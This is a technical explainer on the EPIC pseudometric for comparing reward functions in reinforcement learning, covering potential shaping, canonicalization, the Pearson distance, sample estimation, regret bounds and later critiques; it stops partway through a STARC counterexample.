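# The EPIC distance for comparing reward functions without training a policy

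## Why is it hard to tell whether a learned reward function is right?

The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance measures how far apart two reward functions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. In reinforcement learning, a computer agent learns by trial and error to collect as high a total score as it can, and the reward function is the rule that scores each step it takes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced EPIC as a way to check reward functions learned from human data without first training an agent on them. Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis, Shane Legg, Stuart Russell and Jan Leike, who worked at UC Berkeley, DeepMind and OpenAI, released the paper in June 2020 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. A survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes EPIC as pioneering, and researchers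 still use it, for instance in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026).

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, and lands in a next state s'. The transition dynamics are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. The reward function R(s, a, s') gives a number to every such transition. A policy is a rule for how likely the agent is to take each action in each state, and an agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of that trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

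R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, averaged over starting states and the randomness in the dynamics.

Regret is the return lost, measured by one reward function, when an agent follows a policy optimized for another. If the best possible policy earns a return of 10 under the reward the user intends, and a policy trained on a learned substitute earns 7 under that same intended reward, the regret is 3.

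In a game, the designer can often write the reward down, since the score is already there. Most real tasks offer nothing so convenient. Gleave and colleagues mention a robot that has to insert a peg into a hole using camera images, which is a simple job and still usually needs a learned reward. There are several ways to learn one:

- Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and searches for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal.
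- Preference comparison shows people two stretches of behaviour, asks which is better, and fits a reward function that gives the chosen stretches higher totals.
- Regression fits a reward function directly to numerical labels for individual steps.

To learn rewards from preferences, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers the first stretch is e^x / (e^x + e^y), where x and y are the total rewards of the first and second stretches. If one stretch's total reward is one unit higher, the person has a 73% chance of preferring it. Developers of language models use this kind of reward learning to make their assistants more helpful.

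The data rarely identify a single reward function. A reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, so demonstrations alone can never rule it out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analysed how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of data, and found that many reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data. Some of the differences between these reward functions are harmless because they lead to the same behaviour, but it is hard to tell which ones.

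### The rollout method

Researchers usually test a learned reward function indirectly. They train a policy on it, then score that policy with the ground-truth reward, which is the reward function the learned one is supposed to match (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*). If no ground truth exists, they can still watch what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, because a rollout is a recorded run of a policy.

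Testing a learned reward function by training a policy on it is slow, because each reward function needs its own round of reinforcement learning. In their conference slides, Gleave and colleagues report that a rollout comparison with three random seeds took just over four hours in what they call a simple control task. The result may also depend on the training algorithm, learning rate, batch size and other settings the experimenter chooses. Wulfe and colleagues also object that in driving or healthcare, running an experimental policy to see what it does may be too dangerous.

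Those settings also matter because training can fail. If the learned reward is right but the algorithm does not find a good policy for it, the rollouts look bad and the experimenter wrongly rejects the reward function, a false negative. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that a failed rollout is often ambiguous, because a wrong reward and poor training can produce the same failure.

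False positives are more worrying for safety. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks A first, C second and B last. During testing the agent can reach all three states, so it goes to A, as the user wants, and the rollouts look perfect. In a new environment where A is out of reach, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state, instead of B. The first version of the paper makes the same point with a shopping robot whose user likes apricots, tolerates plums and hates durians. The robot buys apricots until there is a shortage, then buys durians. More rollouts in the original environment would not reveal the mistake, because an optimal policy there never has to choose between B and C.

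Michaud and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a small gridworld. An agent had to reach a goal block that appeared at random in one of two corners, and the true reward was 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. They trained a reward function by regression on the true rewards, which is about as favourable a setting as reward learning can have. It closely matched the true reward on transitions from that environment, but failed on transitions they built by hand. When they removed the goal block, it gave a reward near 1 although the agent had not reached a goal. It also gave a reward near 0 when there were two goal blocks and the agent had just reached one of them. The function had apparently learned to give a high reward whenever no goal block was visible, which happens in the original environment when the agent reaches the block and covers it.

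Policies trained on this faulty reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the correct one, even in a new environment with both goals present, so the rollout method would have passed the reward in both environments. Michaud and colleagues describe a case where the reward would fail. If some object in the environment erased all the goal blocks, an agent optimizing the learned reward would go to that object and earn a true return of zero.

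Some researchers judge a learned reward function by how well the policy trained alongside it performs, which makes false positives even more likely. Preference-based methods train the two together so that the policy can generate fresh behaviour for people to compare. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the learned rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied the original policy's training budget, up to eight million steps. A larger budget raised the original policy's true return but lowered that of the new policies. They suggest that a well-trained policy supplies mostly good behaviour for comparison, so the reward function learns little about the poor behaviour that a new policy has to get past. Training from scratch is therefore a better test than looking at the original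 policy, though it takes more computation and would still have missed the gridworld error.

### Accuracy on a test set

A check that takes less compute is to hold back some of the human data and see whether the learned reward predicts it. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object in *STARC* (2023) that this only shows that the reward is accurate on data like the test set. Once an agent starts to optimise the reward, it visits different transitions, and the reward may be wrong on those.

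Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a learned reward function, called a reward model, scores the language model's answers. Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure ranking accuracy, which is how often the better of two answers gets the higher score. *R-Align* (2026) reports on two reward models with similar benchmark results, each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model's performance on outside tests kept improving in one run and collapsed in the other.

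*RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that its scores strongly predict how useful a reward model is for picking the best of several finished answers. For RLHF training, much also depends on whether the reward model and the language model come from the same family. One reason ranking accuracy only weakly predicts training results may be that it treats every mistake as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some mistakes do no harm to training, or even help it. Adjusting the accuracy score for harm usually improved its correlation with the trained model's performance, but the correlation could still be weak.

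### Subtracting one reward from the other

The remaining option is to compare the learned reward function directly with the true one. This requires knowing the true reward, and Michaud and colleagues note that people turn to reward learning precisely when nobody can write it down. The comparison is therefore most useful in benchmarks, where the designers know the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest two other uses. A benchmark's creators could fit a proxy reward to a very large set of human data and treat it as the truth when they test methods on less data. Researchers could also cluster reward functions learned by different methods, on the theory that a large cluster is more likely to be correct. The second idea is weaker, since several methods can agree because they all learned from the same biased labels.

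Even when the true reward function is known, the obvious way to compare a learned one with it, the L₂ distance, is unreliable. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two functions over all transitions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that it can overstate or understate how much two reward functions meaningfully differ.

Multiplying a reward R by a positive constant c scales every return by the same factor, so R and cR rank all policies identically, but the L₂ distance between them grows without limit as c grows. For example, if R gives 2 for reaching A, 1 for B and 0 for C, then 100R gives 200, 100 and 0, and the L₂ distance over the three values is about 221. Two rewards can also be close together and rank policies in opposite orders. In the same example, 0.001R favours A and −0.001R favours C, but the distance between them is less than 0.005.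 The same is true of εR and −εR for any small positive ε, provided that R ranks some policies above others.

Differences in scale are easy to remove, for example by dividing each reward function by its size. Another kind of harmless difference is harder to see.

### Potential shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise take too long to find the goal. This is called reward shaping, and it can backfire. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

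Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at the right-hand end worth 100. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. If every move to the right also earns a bonus of 3, a step right gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Each round trip then gains 1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever does better than one that reaches the goal. The remedy is to give each position a height, here 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, and to replace the bonus with the change in height. A step right still gives 2, but a step back gives −4, so a round trip totals −2, the same as with no bonus.

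Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this in general form. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, and replace R with

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. To see why it leaves the optimal policies alone, add up the extra terms along a trajectory of T steps, with the discounting that the return applies:

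[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the trajectory goes on. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence because it doesn't choose its starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same whatever the transition dynamics. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force field in physics, such as gravity, where the energy needed to move an object depends only on the two end points, not on the path between them.

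Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any additive change to the reward other than potential shaping will alter the optimal policies for some reward function and some transition dynamics. Further changes can be safe when the dynamics are known, but someone who doesn't know which dynamics the agent will face can rely only on potential shaping and positive scaling.

Adding a constant c to every reward also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because it is a special case of shaping. When γ < 1, we can give every state the same potential, Φ = c/(γ − 1), so that the shaping term is γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ = c. For example, with γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the potential is −10 everywhere, and each transition gains −9 + 10 = 1.

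### Equivalent reward functions

Gleave and colleagues combine shaping and scaling into one definition. Two bounded reward functions R_A and R_B are equivalent if there is a positive constant λ and a bounded potential Φ such that, for every transition,

R_B(s, a, s') = λR_A(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, whatever the starting state and transition probabilities. This is a much stricter standard than agreement in one test environment, and the learned reward in the A, B, C example does not meet it. If both reward functions there depend only on the state the agent reaches, they can be equivalent only if Φ is constant, because a potential that varied between states would make the reward also depend on the state the agent leaves. The two functions could then differ only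 by a positive multiple and a constant shift, neither of which can swap the order of B and C.

A good distance should be zero between equivalent reward functions, even when their values differ. A metric can't do this, because it gives zero only when two objects are identical. Gleave and colleagues therefore look for a pseudometric. A pseudometric d satisfies d(x, x) = 0, symmetry, d(x, y) = d(y, x), and the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), but it may also give zero for two different objects. The triangle inequality makes a proxy reward usable in a benchmark. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward, and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the proxy, then the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward, so there is no need to compare those two directly.

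## How is the EPIC distance computed?

Gleave and colleagues construct their pseudometric in two steps. First, they convert each reward function into a standard version that is the same for all reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. Then they measure how strongly the two standard versions correlate, which does not depend on their scale.

### Canonical shaping

Looking at a learned reward function doesn't show which potential Φ, if any, is mixed into it. But shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward of every transition out of state s, so a high potential lowers the average reward for leaving that state. Canonical shaping uses these averages to undo the shaping.

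The averages require a distribution D_S over states and a distribution D_A over actions. Let S and S' be two independent draws from D_S, and let A be a draw from D_A. The average reward for leaving s, when the action and the next state are random, is

m(s) = E[R(s, A, S')],

where E is the average over the random draws. For a particular transition from s to s' by action a, the canonically shaped reward is

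C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γE[m(S)].

Written out in full, the three terms after R(s, a, s') are E[γR(s', A, S')], −E[R(s, A, S')] and −E[γR(S, A, S')].

The two middle terms, γm(s') − m(s), are potential shaping with m as the potential. The last term is a constant, and adding a constant is also potential shaping when γ < 1. The canonical version therefore has the same optimal policies as the original reward in every environment.

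Subtracting m(s) removes the potential of the state the agent leaves, because Φ(s) lowers R(s, a, s') and m(s) by the same amount. Adding γm(s') likewise removes the potential of the state the agent enters. If every reward rises by c, the first three terms change by c, γc and −c, which sum to γc, and the last term subtracts this γc.

To prove that shaping cancels completely, replace R with a shaped version R' and see what the shaping adds to each term of the definition:

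| Term | Amount that shaping adds |
|---|---|
| R'(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| E[γR'(s', A, S')] | γ²E[Φ(S')] − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R'(s, A, S')] | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S')] |
| −E[γR'(S, A, S')] | γE[Φ(S)] − γ²E[Φ(S')] |

Everything that depends on s or s' cancels, as do the γ² terms, leaving γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')]. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that EPIC needs S and S' to have the same distribution for this remainder to vanish. Both come from D_S, so the two averages are equal and C(R') = C(R).

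If S and S' had different distributions, the remainder would still be the same number for every transition, so the second step of EPIC would remove it. The remainder could vary between transitions, which would be a problem, only if the distribution of S' depended on s or s'.

Gleave and colleagues describe the canonical reward in their conference slides as the shaped and shifted version of R whose mean reward for leaving any state is zero. This follows from the formula, since averaging C(R) over random actions and next states from a fixed s gives m(s) + γE[m(S')] − m(s) − γE[m(S)], which is zero.

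For γ < 1, no other reward function in the same shaping class has this property. Further shaping by some Φ would change the average reward for leaving s by γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s). If this change is zero in every state, Φ must be constant, because γE[Φ(S')] doesn't depend on s. That constant must equal γ times itself, so it is zero. Canonical shaping therefore picks exactly one reward function from each class, which is how Jenner and colleagues define a canonicalization.

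### The Pearson distance

The second step compares the two canonical rewards on transitions from a coverage distribution D, which determines how much each transition counts. For a random transition from D, let X be the first canonical reward and Y the second. The Pearson correlation ρ between X and Y is 1 if the points (X, Y) lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if X and Y have no linear relationship.

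To calculate it, first standardise each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

Z(X) = (X − E[X]) / σ_X

The correlation is then ρ(X, Y) = E[Z(X)Z(Y)], and the Pearson distance is

D_ρ(X, Y) = √((1 − ρ(X, Y))/2).

The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the canonical rewards:

D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) = D_ρ(C(R_A)(S, A, S'), C(R_B)(S, A, S')), with (S, A, S') drawn from D.

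S, A and S' have a different meaning here than in the definition of canonical shaping. Wulfe and colleagues note that canonical shaping draws them independently, while the Pearson step draws them jointly. S' can therefore be a state that really follows from S and A in the Pearson step.

The distance is 0 when ρ = 1 and 1 when ρ = −1. Because of the square root, uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart rather than 0.5, and a small distance requires a very high correlation. A correlation of 0.9 still gives a distance of about 0.22, and a distance of 0.1 requires a correlation of 0.98.

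Multiplying X by a positive number a and adding c doesn't change Z(X), because subtracting the mean removes c and dividing by the standard deviation removes a. The correlation and the distance don't change either. Canonical shaping is linear, so C(λR) = λC(R), and the Pearson step removes the factor λ. The two steps together give a distance of zero between any two equivalent reward functions, provided their canonical rewards vary over D.

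Both standard deviations must be nonzero because the correlation is computed by dividing by them. A reward function that is zero everywhere, or that consists only of potential shaping, has a canonical reward of zero on every transition. Its correlation with any other reward is undefined, so an implementation needs a separate rule for this case.

Symmetry is immediate, because ρ(X, Y) = ρ(Y, X). The triangle inequality takes a few lines. Each standardised variable has a mean square of 1, so

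E[(Z(X) − Z(Y))²] = 1 + 1 − 2ρ(X, Y) = 4D_ρ(X, Y)².

Now take a third variable W and split the difference between W and Y into two parts, U = Z(W) − Z(X) and V = Z(X) − Z(Y). Then

4D_ρ(W, Y)² = E[(U + V)²] = E[U²] + E[V²] + 2E[UV].

The first two terms are 4D_ρ(W, X)² and 4D_ρ(X, Y)². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the third, because E[UV] ≤ √(E[U²]E[V²]) = 4D_ρ(W, X)D_ρ(X, Y). Dividing everything by 4 gives

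D_ρ(W, Y)² ≤ D_ρ(W, X)² + D_ρ(X, Y)² + 2D_ρ(W, X)D_ρ(X, Y) = (D_ρ(W, X) + D_ρ(X, Y))²,

and taking square roots gives the triangle inequality.

Without the square root in the definition, the triangle inequality would fail. Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.5 between W and X, 0.5 between X and Y, and −0.5 between W and Y. Then (1 − ρ)/2 is 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, so the direct distance from W to Y would be greater than the total distance through X. With the square root, the distances are 0.5, 0.5 and about 0.87, which satisfy the inequality.

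### An example with two states

Suppose an environment has two states, x and y, and the agent chooses which state comes next. The discount factor is 0.5, and all distributions are uniform. The reward function R gives 1 for arriving at y and 0 for arriving at x. R' is R shaped with the potential Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 2. A third reward function, Q, gives 1 for staying and 0 for switching.

| Transition | R | R' | Canonical R and R' | Q | Canonical Q |
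|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x to y | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| y to x | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| y to y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

R gives the same reward for staying in y as for moving from x to y, but R' gives 0 for staying and 2 for moving. The raw values of R and R' have a correlation of about 0.71, so their Pearson distance is about 0.38, even though the two reward functions have the same optimal policies.

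Canonical shaping removes the difference. Under R', the average reward is (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for transitions from x and (−2 + 0)/2 = −1 for transitions from y. The average over both states is 0, so the constant term is 0. The transition from x to y has the canonical reward 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 0.5, and the transition from y to x has −2 + 0.5 × 1 − (−1) = −0.5. Under R, the average reward is 0.5 for transitions from either state, so canonical shaping subtracts 0.5 from each reward. Both functions therefore have the same four canonical values, so the EPIC distance is 0.

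Q also has an average reward of 0.5 for leaving either state. Its canonical values agree with those of R on transitions out of y and have the opposite sign on transitions out of x, so the correlation is 0 and the EPIC distance is about 0.71. An agent that starts in y stays there forever under both reward functions, so a rollout from y would not distinguish them. An agent that starts in x moves to y under R but stays in x under Q.

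Gleave and colleagues give a similar demonstration in a gridworld of nine cells, where the agent can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. They could calculate the distances exactly because there are so few states. Two of their reward functions, Sparse and Dense, look dissimilar when plotted on the grid, but Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, so the EPIC distance between them is 0.

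Two other reward functions, Path and Cliff, are 0.27 apart, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. When every move succeeds, they have the same optimal policy, so the rollout method could wrongly treat them as equivalent. Their optimal policies differ if the grid is slippery and the agent sometimes moves in a direction it did not choose. Cliff has a much heavier penalty beside the shortest route, so its optimal policy takes a safer route further away, while Path's does not. The EPIC distance reflects this difference even if the agent never slips in the test environment, because the coverage distribution includes every action in every cell, including moves off the route.

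### Estimating the distance from samples

In a large environment it is impossible to average over all states and actions. Gleave and colleagues estimate the distance from samples instead:

1. Draw a batch of N_V transitions (s, a, s') from the coverage distribution D.
2. Draw a second batch of N_M pairs (x, u), with the state x from D_S and the action u from D_A.
3. For each transition in the first batch, calculate R(s, a, s') plus γ times the mean of R(s', u, x) over the second batch, minus the mean of R(s, u, x) over the second batch.
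4. Do the same for the other reward function, using the same two batches.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of N_V values and convert it into a Pearson distance.

The third step leaves out the constant term, γE[R(S, A, S')], because it does not affect the Pearson distance. Estimating it would take on the order of N_M² extra reward evaluations. Without it, the amount of computation is O(N_V·N_M), proportional to the product of the two batch sizes. Nyanhongo and colleagues keep the constant in their version of the algorithm, so their computation grows with the larger of N_V·N_M and N_M².

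Gleave and colleagues set both batch sizes to 32,768 and by their count needed about 1.07 billion reward queries, but these queries involve no training, and the two batches use only 65,536 time steps of experience from the environment. They repeated the estimate with 30 random seeds and calculated a confidence interval. As a rule of thumb, they suggest increasing the number of samples until the interval is narrow enough.

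A small second batch makes the estimate noisier, but potential shaping still doesn't affect it. Both means in the third step use the same sampled states, so shaping changes every value by the same amount, (γ² − γ)Φ̄, where Φ̄ is the average potential of those states. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change the correlation. The estimated distance between equivalent reward functions is therefore zero at any sample size, apart from rounding errors.

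This exact cancellation requires a reward for every combination of states and actions in the third step. A neural network can supply one for any input, but a fixed dataset of recorded rewards usually has gaps. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested the effect of these gaps using eight states, one action and a reward of 1 everywhere. They then added random shaping with potentials of up to 20 in size, which should leave the canonical reward at 0. Over 1,000 simulations, the canonical reward they calculated for one transition had a standard deviation of 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing. The error arises because the algorithm still divides by the full batch size N_M when some of the rewards in the sum are missing.

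### Choosing the distributions

The user has to choose D_S, D_A and D. Shaping cancels whatever D_S and D_A are, but the choice affects the distance between reward functions that are not equivalent. Canonical shaping uses averages, so an error in the reward for one transition spreads to the canonical rewards of others. Gleave and colleagues calculate how far. If the reward for taking action u in state x and landing in x' changes by λ, the correction that canonical shaping adds to any reward changes by at most

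|λ| × (1 + γD_S(x)) × D_A(u) × D_S(x').

The effect is large only if u and x' are likely to be drawn. With nine states, five actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.99, an error of 1 on one transition changes the corrections by at most 0.025. If there is only one action and D_S assigns probability one half to a single state, an error of 1 in the reward for staying in that state can change a correction by about 0.75. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend spreading D_S and D_A broadly, so that no single transition has much influence.

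In its experiments, "Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" takes D_S and D_A from the coverage distribution by pooling the states and actions that occur in it, ignoring which state followed which. Many of the resulting combinations can't occur in the environment. A 10 × 10 grid, an example from Nyanhongo and colleagues, has 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that can only step up, down, left or right has fewer than 400 possible transitions. Canonical shaping still requires rewards for impossible transitions, such as a jump from one corner to another.

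Gleave and colleagues accept comparing rewards on impossible transitions because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. Wulfe and colleagues object that a learned reward function has not been trained on such transitions. They give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, for which the learned reward is likely to be arbitrary. The objection doesn't apply to hand-written reward functions like those in the two examples above, where every value is deliberate, but EPIC is meant for learned ones.

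Jenner and colleagues propose a different representative that avoids impossible transitions. For each state, the weighted sum of its rewards on transitions out equals γ times the weighted sum on transitions in. This representative also has the smallest weighted L₂ size in the shaping class. Finding it requires solving a system of equations with one unknown per state, which is harder in large environments than computing EPIC's averages.

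The coverage distribution D affects the result more directly. In the two-state example, suppose D_S stays uniform but a proportion p of the transitions in D start in y, with the next state still random. The canonical values of R and Q agree on transitions out of y and are opposite on transitions out of x, so the correlation is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 and the EPIC distance is √(1 − p). The distance is about 0.71 when half the transitions start in y, about 0.32 when nine-tenths do, and 0 when all of them do. The reward functions stay the same, and the distance falls because D puts less weight on the transitions where they disagree.

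Gleave and colleagues warn in their slides that EPIC overestimates similarity when coverage is narrow and underestimates it when coverage is broad. Narrow coverage can miss transitions on which the reward functions disagree, as in the last case, while very broad coverage can include disagreements about transitions the agent will never make. They recommend covering a wide range of plausible transitions, for example by recording a policy that acts at random, and leaving out unlikely or impossible ones.

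## What does a small EPIC distance guarantee?

Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance between a learned reward function and the true one puts an upper limit on regret, which is how much an agent would lose by optimising the learned reward. Users need this limit to interpret a distance of, say, 0.05, because they can't work out the possible loss from the distance alone.

### The regret bound

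Take an environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions R_A and R_B, and an optimal policy for each, π_A and π_B. Let G_A(π) be the expected return of policy π as measured by R_A. The theorem is

G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ · D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ).

The left-hand side is the regret under R_A from following π_B. On the right, 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of the discount weights over all time steps, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

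‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of R_A as the square root of the average squared reward over random transitions (the root mean square). The L₂ distance described earlier adds up the squares instead of averaging them. If a reward function gives 1 on each of 405 transitions, its root mean square is 1, while the square root of the summed squares is about 20.

K measures how well the coverage distribution D covers the transitions the two policies make. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition must be at most K times the probability of that transition under D. For example, if π_B makes a transition with probability 0.5 at some time step and D gives that transition a probability of 0.01, K must be at least 50. If D gives it a probability of zero, no K is large enough and the theorem provides no limit.

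### Outline of the proof

The proof starts by dividing each canonical reward by its own size, which gives the standardised rewards Z_A and Z_B. Neither step changes the optimal policies. Canonical rewards average zero, so this is the same standardisation as in the Pearson distance, and

‖Z_A − Z_B‖₂ = 2D_EPIC(R_A, R_B).

The average absolute value of a quantity is never larger than its root mean square, so the average gap between Z_A and Z_B over D is also at most 2D_EPIC.

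Next, consider one policy and its return under each standardised reward. At every step the expected gap between the two rewards is at most K times the average gap over D. Adding up the discounted steps, the two returns differ by at most Δ = 2K·D_EPIC/(1 − γ). Three comparisons then limit the regret:

- π_A earns at most Δ more under Z_A than under Z_B.
- Under Z_B, π_A earns no more than π_B, because π_B is optimal for Z_B.
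- π_B earns at most Δ more under Z_B than under Z_A.

Under Z_A, therefore, π_A earns at most 2Δ = 4K·D_EPIC/(1 − γ) more than π_B. Multiplying this bound by the size of the canonical reward returns it to the original scale. The canonical reward has four terms, each no larger in size than ‖R_A‖₂, so its size is at most 4‖R_A‖₂, and 4 × 4 gives the 16 in the theorem. Nyanhongo and colleagues adapt this proof to their own distance, SRRD, whose canonical reward has eight terms, and get 32 instead.

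The first step has a gap, because canonical rewards are only certain to average zero over D if D draws the state, action and next state independently, from the same distributions as canonical shaping. Skalse and colleagues point out in *STARC* that Gleave and colleagues allow other choices of D, and that some of their results fail for those choices. In the nine-cell gridworld, for example, D contains only the next state that each move leads to, so the next state is not independent of the state and action.

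We can easily repair the gap by standardising the canonical rewards as the Pearson distance already does, subtracting the mean over D and dividing by the standard deviation. The rest of the argument still works, and the bound becomes 4Kσ_A·D_EPIC/(1 − γ), where σ_A is the standard deviation of the canonical version of R_A over D.

Continuous environments need a further assumption. An optimal policy there may follow a single path, to which D gives zero probability. Changing the reward along that path could cause any amount of regret without affecting the EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards are Lipschitz, meaning that the rewards of two transitions differ by at most L times the distance between them. In its simplest form, their limit is then

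16‖R_A‖₂ · (D_EPIC/(1 − γ) + L·Σγᵗ B(t)).

B(t) is the larger of two Wasserstein distances, one for each policy, between D and the distribution of transitions that the policy makes at step t. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This second term stays positive even when the EPIC distance is zero. A separate theorem shows that the regret still goes to zero as the EPIC distance does, if the density of D is at least some positive minimum everywhere and the policies do not concentrate on single points.

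### Environments the agent has not seen

The EPIC bound can cover environments where no policy has run, unlike a rollout, because computing the distance doesn't use the transition dynamics or the starting state. The dynamics affect the bound only through K.

If D is uniform over all combinations of |S| states, |A| actions and |S| next states, each transition has probability 1/(|S|²|A|). No transition can have a probability above 1 under any policy, so K = |S|²|A| is large enough in every environment with those states and actions. A single EPIC distance therefore bounds the regret in all of these environments.

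A distribution recorded in the training environment doesn't offer this protection. If a door is locked in training but open in deployment, the recordings contain no transitions through it. A policy that uses the door makes a transition that has zero probability under D, so the theorem no longer applies.

### How loose the bound is

Suppose all rewards lie between −M and M. Returns then lie between −M/(1 − γ) and M/(1 − γ), so regret can never exceed 2M/(1 − γ). The theorem adds information only when its limit is lower than this. If ‖R_A‖₂ is close to M, that requires 16K·D_EPIC < 2, or

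D_EPIC < 1/(8K).

Nine states and five actions give 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 combinations of state, action and next state. An optimal policy that reaches a goal cell and stays there eventually repeats one transition with probability 1, so K is 405 under uniform coverage.

| Coverage distribution | K | The limit is informative below | Correlation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all 405 combinations | 405 | 0.0003 | 0.9999998 |
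| Uniform over 45 state–action pairs, with the next state that each leads to | 45 | 0.003 | 0.99998 |
| Perfect match with both policies | 1 | 0.125 | 0.97 |

Even the last row, where K = 1, doesn't give a useful bound. K can equal 1 only if both policies produce exactly the distribution D at every step, in which case they earn the same return and the regret is zero.

The limit is informative at somewhat larger distances for sparse rewards, because their root mean square is far below their maximum. If R_A gives 1 on a single transition out of 405 and 0 on the rest, ‖R_A‖₂ is about 0.05, and under uniform coverage the limit becomes informative at a distance of about 0.003 instead of 0.0003. That is still far below the distance of 0.27 between Path and Cliff.

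Gleave and colleagues note that the bound is tightest when D resembles the transitions of the two optimal policies. Finding those policies requires the training that EPIC is meant to avoid, and the broad coverage recommended earlier makes K large, which loosens the bound. The theorem establishes that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but evidence that a distance such as 0.05 implies low regret has to come from experiments.

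### Regret compared with what the agent could earn

*STARC*, which Skalse wrote with Gleave and others, extends the bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies, and then criticises it. If R_B ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the return under R_A by at most a constant times the size of R_A times the EPIC distance. The constant is the same for all transition dynamics. The extension is useful because training rarely ends at an exactly optimal policy.

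They criticize the use of R_A's size on the right-hand side. A loss of 1 is trivial if the best policy earns 1,000 and the worst earns 0, but a complete failure if the best earns only 1. They argue that regret should therefore be compared with the attainable range, which is the return of the best policy minus that of the worst. A reward function can be very large and still have a tiny attainable range, because the agent may have no influence over most of the reward.

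This can happen through S'-redistribution, which changes how reward is spread over next states without changing its expected value for each state and action. If an action leads to x or y with equal probability, giving a reward of 1 for either has the same expected value as giving 1,001 for x and −999 for y. The agent can't choose between x and y once it has acted, so every policy's expected return stays the same.

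Skalse and colleagues use this to construct pairs of reward functions that are almost identical according to EPIC but want opposite behaviour. They start with two opposite reward functions, make both very small, and add nearly the same large S'-redistribution term to each. For example, suppose that a coin toss decides whether the next state is x or y, whatever the agent does. There are two actions, a and b, and the rewards do not depend on the current state:

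| Action | Next state | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| a | y | −0.99 | −1.01 |
| b | x | −1.01 | −0.99 |
| b | y | 0.99 | 1.01 |

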